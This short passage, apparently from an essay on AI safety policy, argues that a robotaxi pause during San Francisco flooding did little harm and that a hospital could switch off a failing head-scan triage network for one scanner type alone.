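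The calculation assumes that the fleet's average safety advantage also holds in heavy rain, but a flood failure casts doubt on that. It also assumes that everyone still travels, but on 23 November San Francisco officials were asking people to avoid nonessential trips, so the pause probably did very little harm. Finally, it adds up injuries without accounting for who suffers them. A passenger can choose a robotaxi for its overall record, but a worker in a closed freeway lane gets little benefit from that record and bears the risk if the cars return too soon.

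The same reasoning favours a narrow restriction even more strongly in a hospital. If a network that sorts head scans by urgency misses bleeds in images from one type of scanner, the hospital can switch it off for that type alone. Those patients then wait in the ordinary queue, where the network was already leaving them. Switching the network off everywhere would also delay the patients whose bleeds it still finds.
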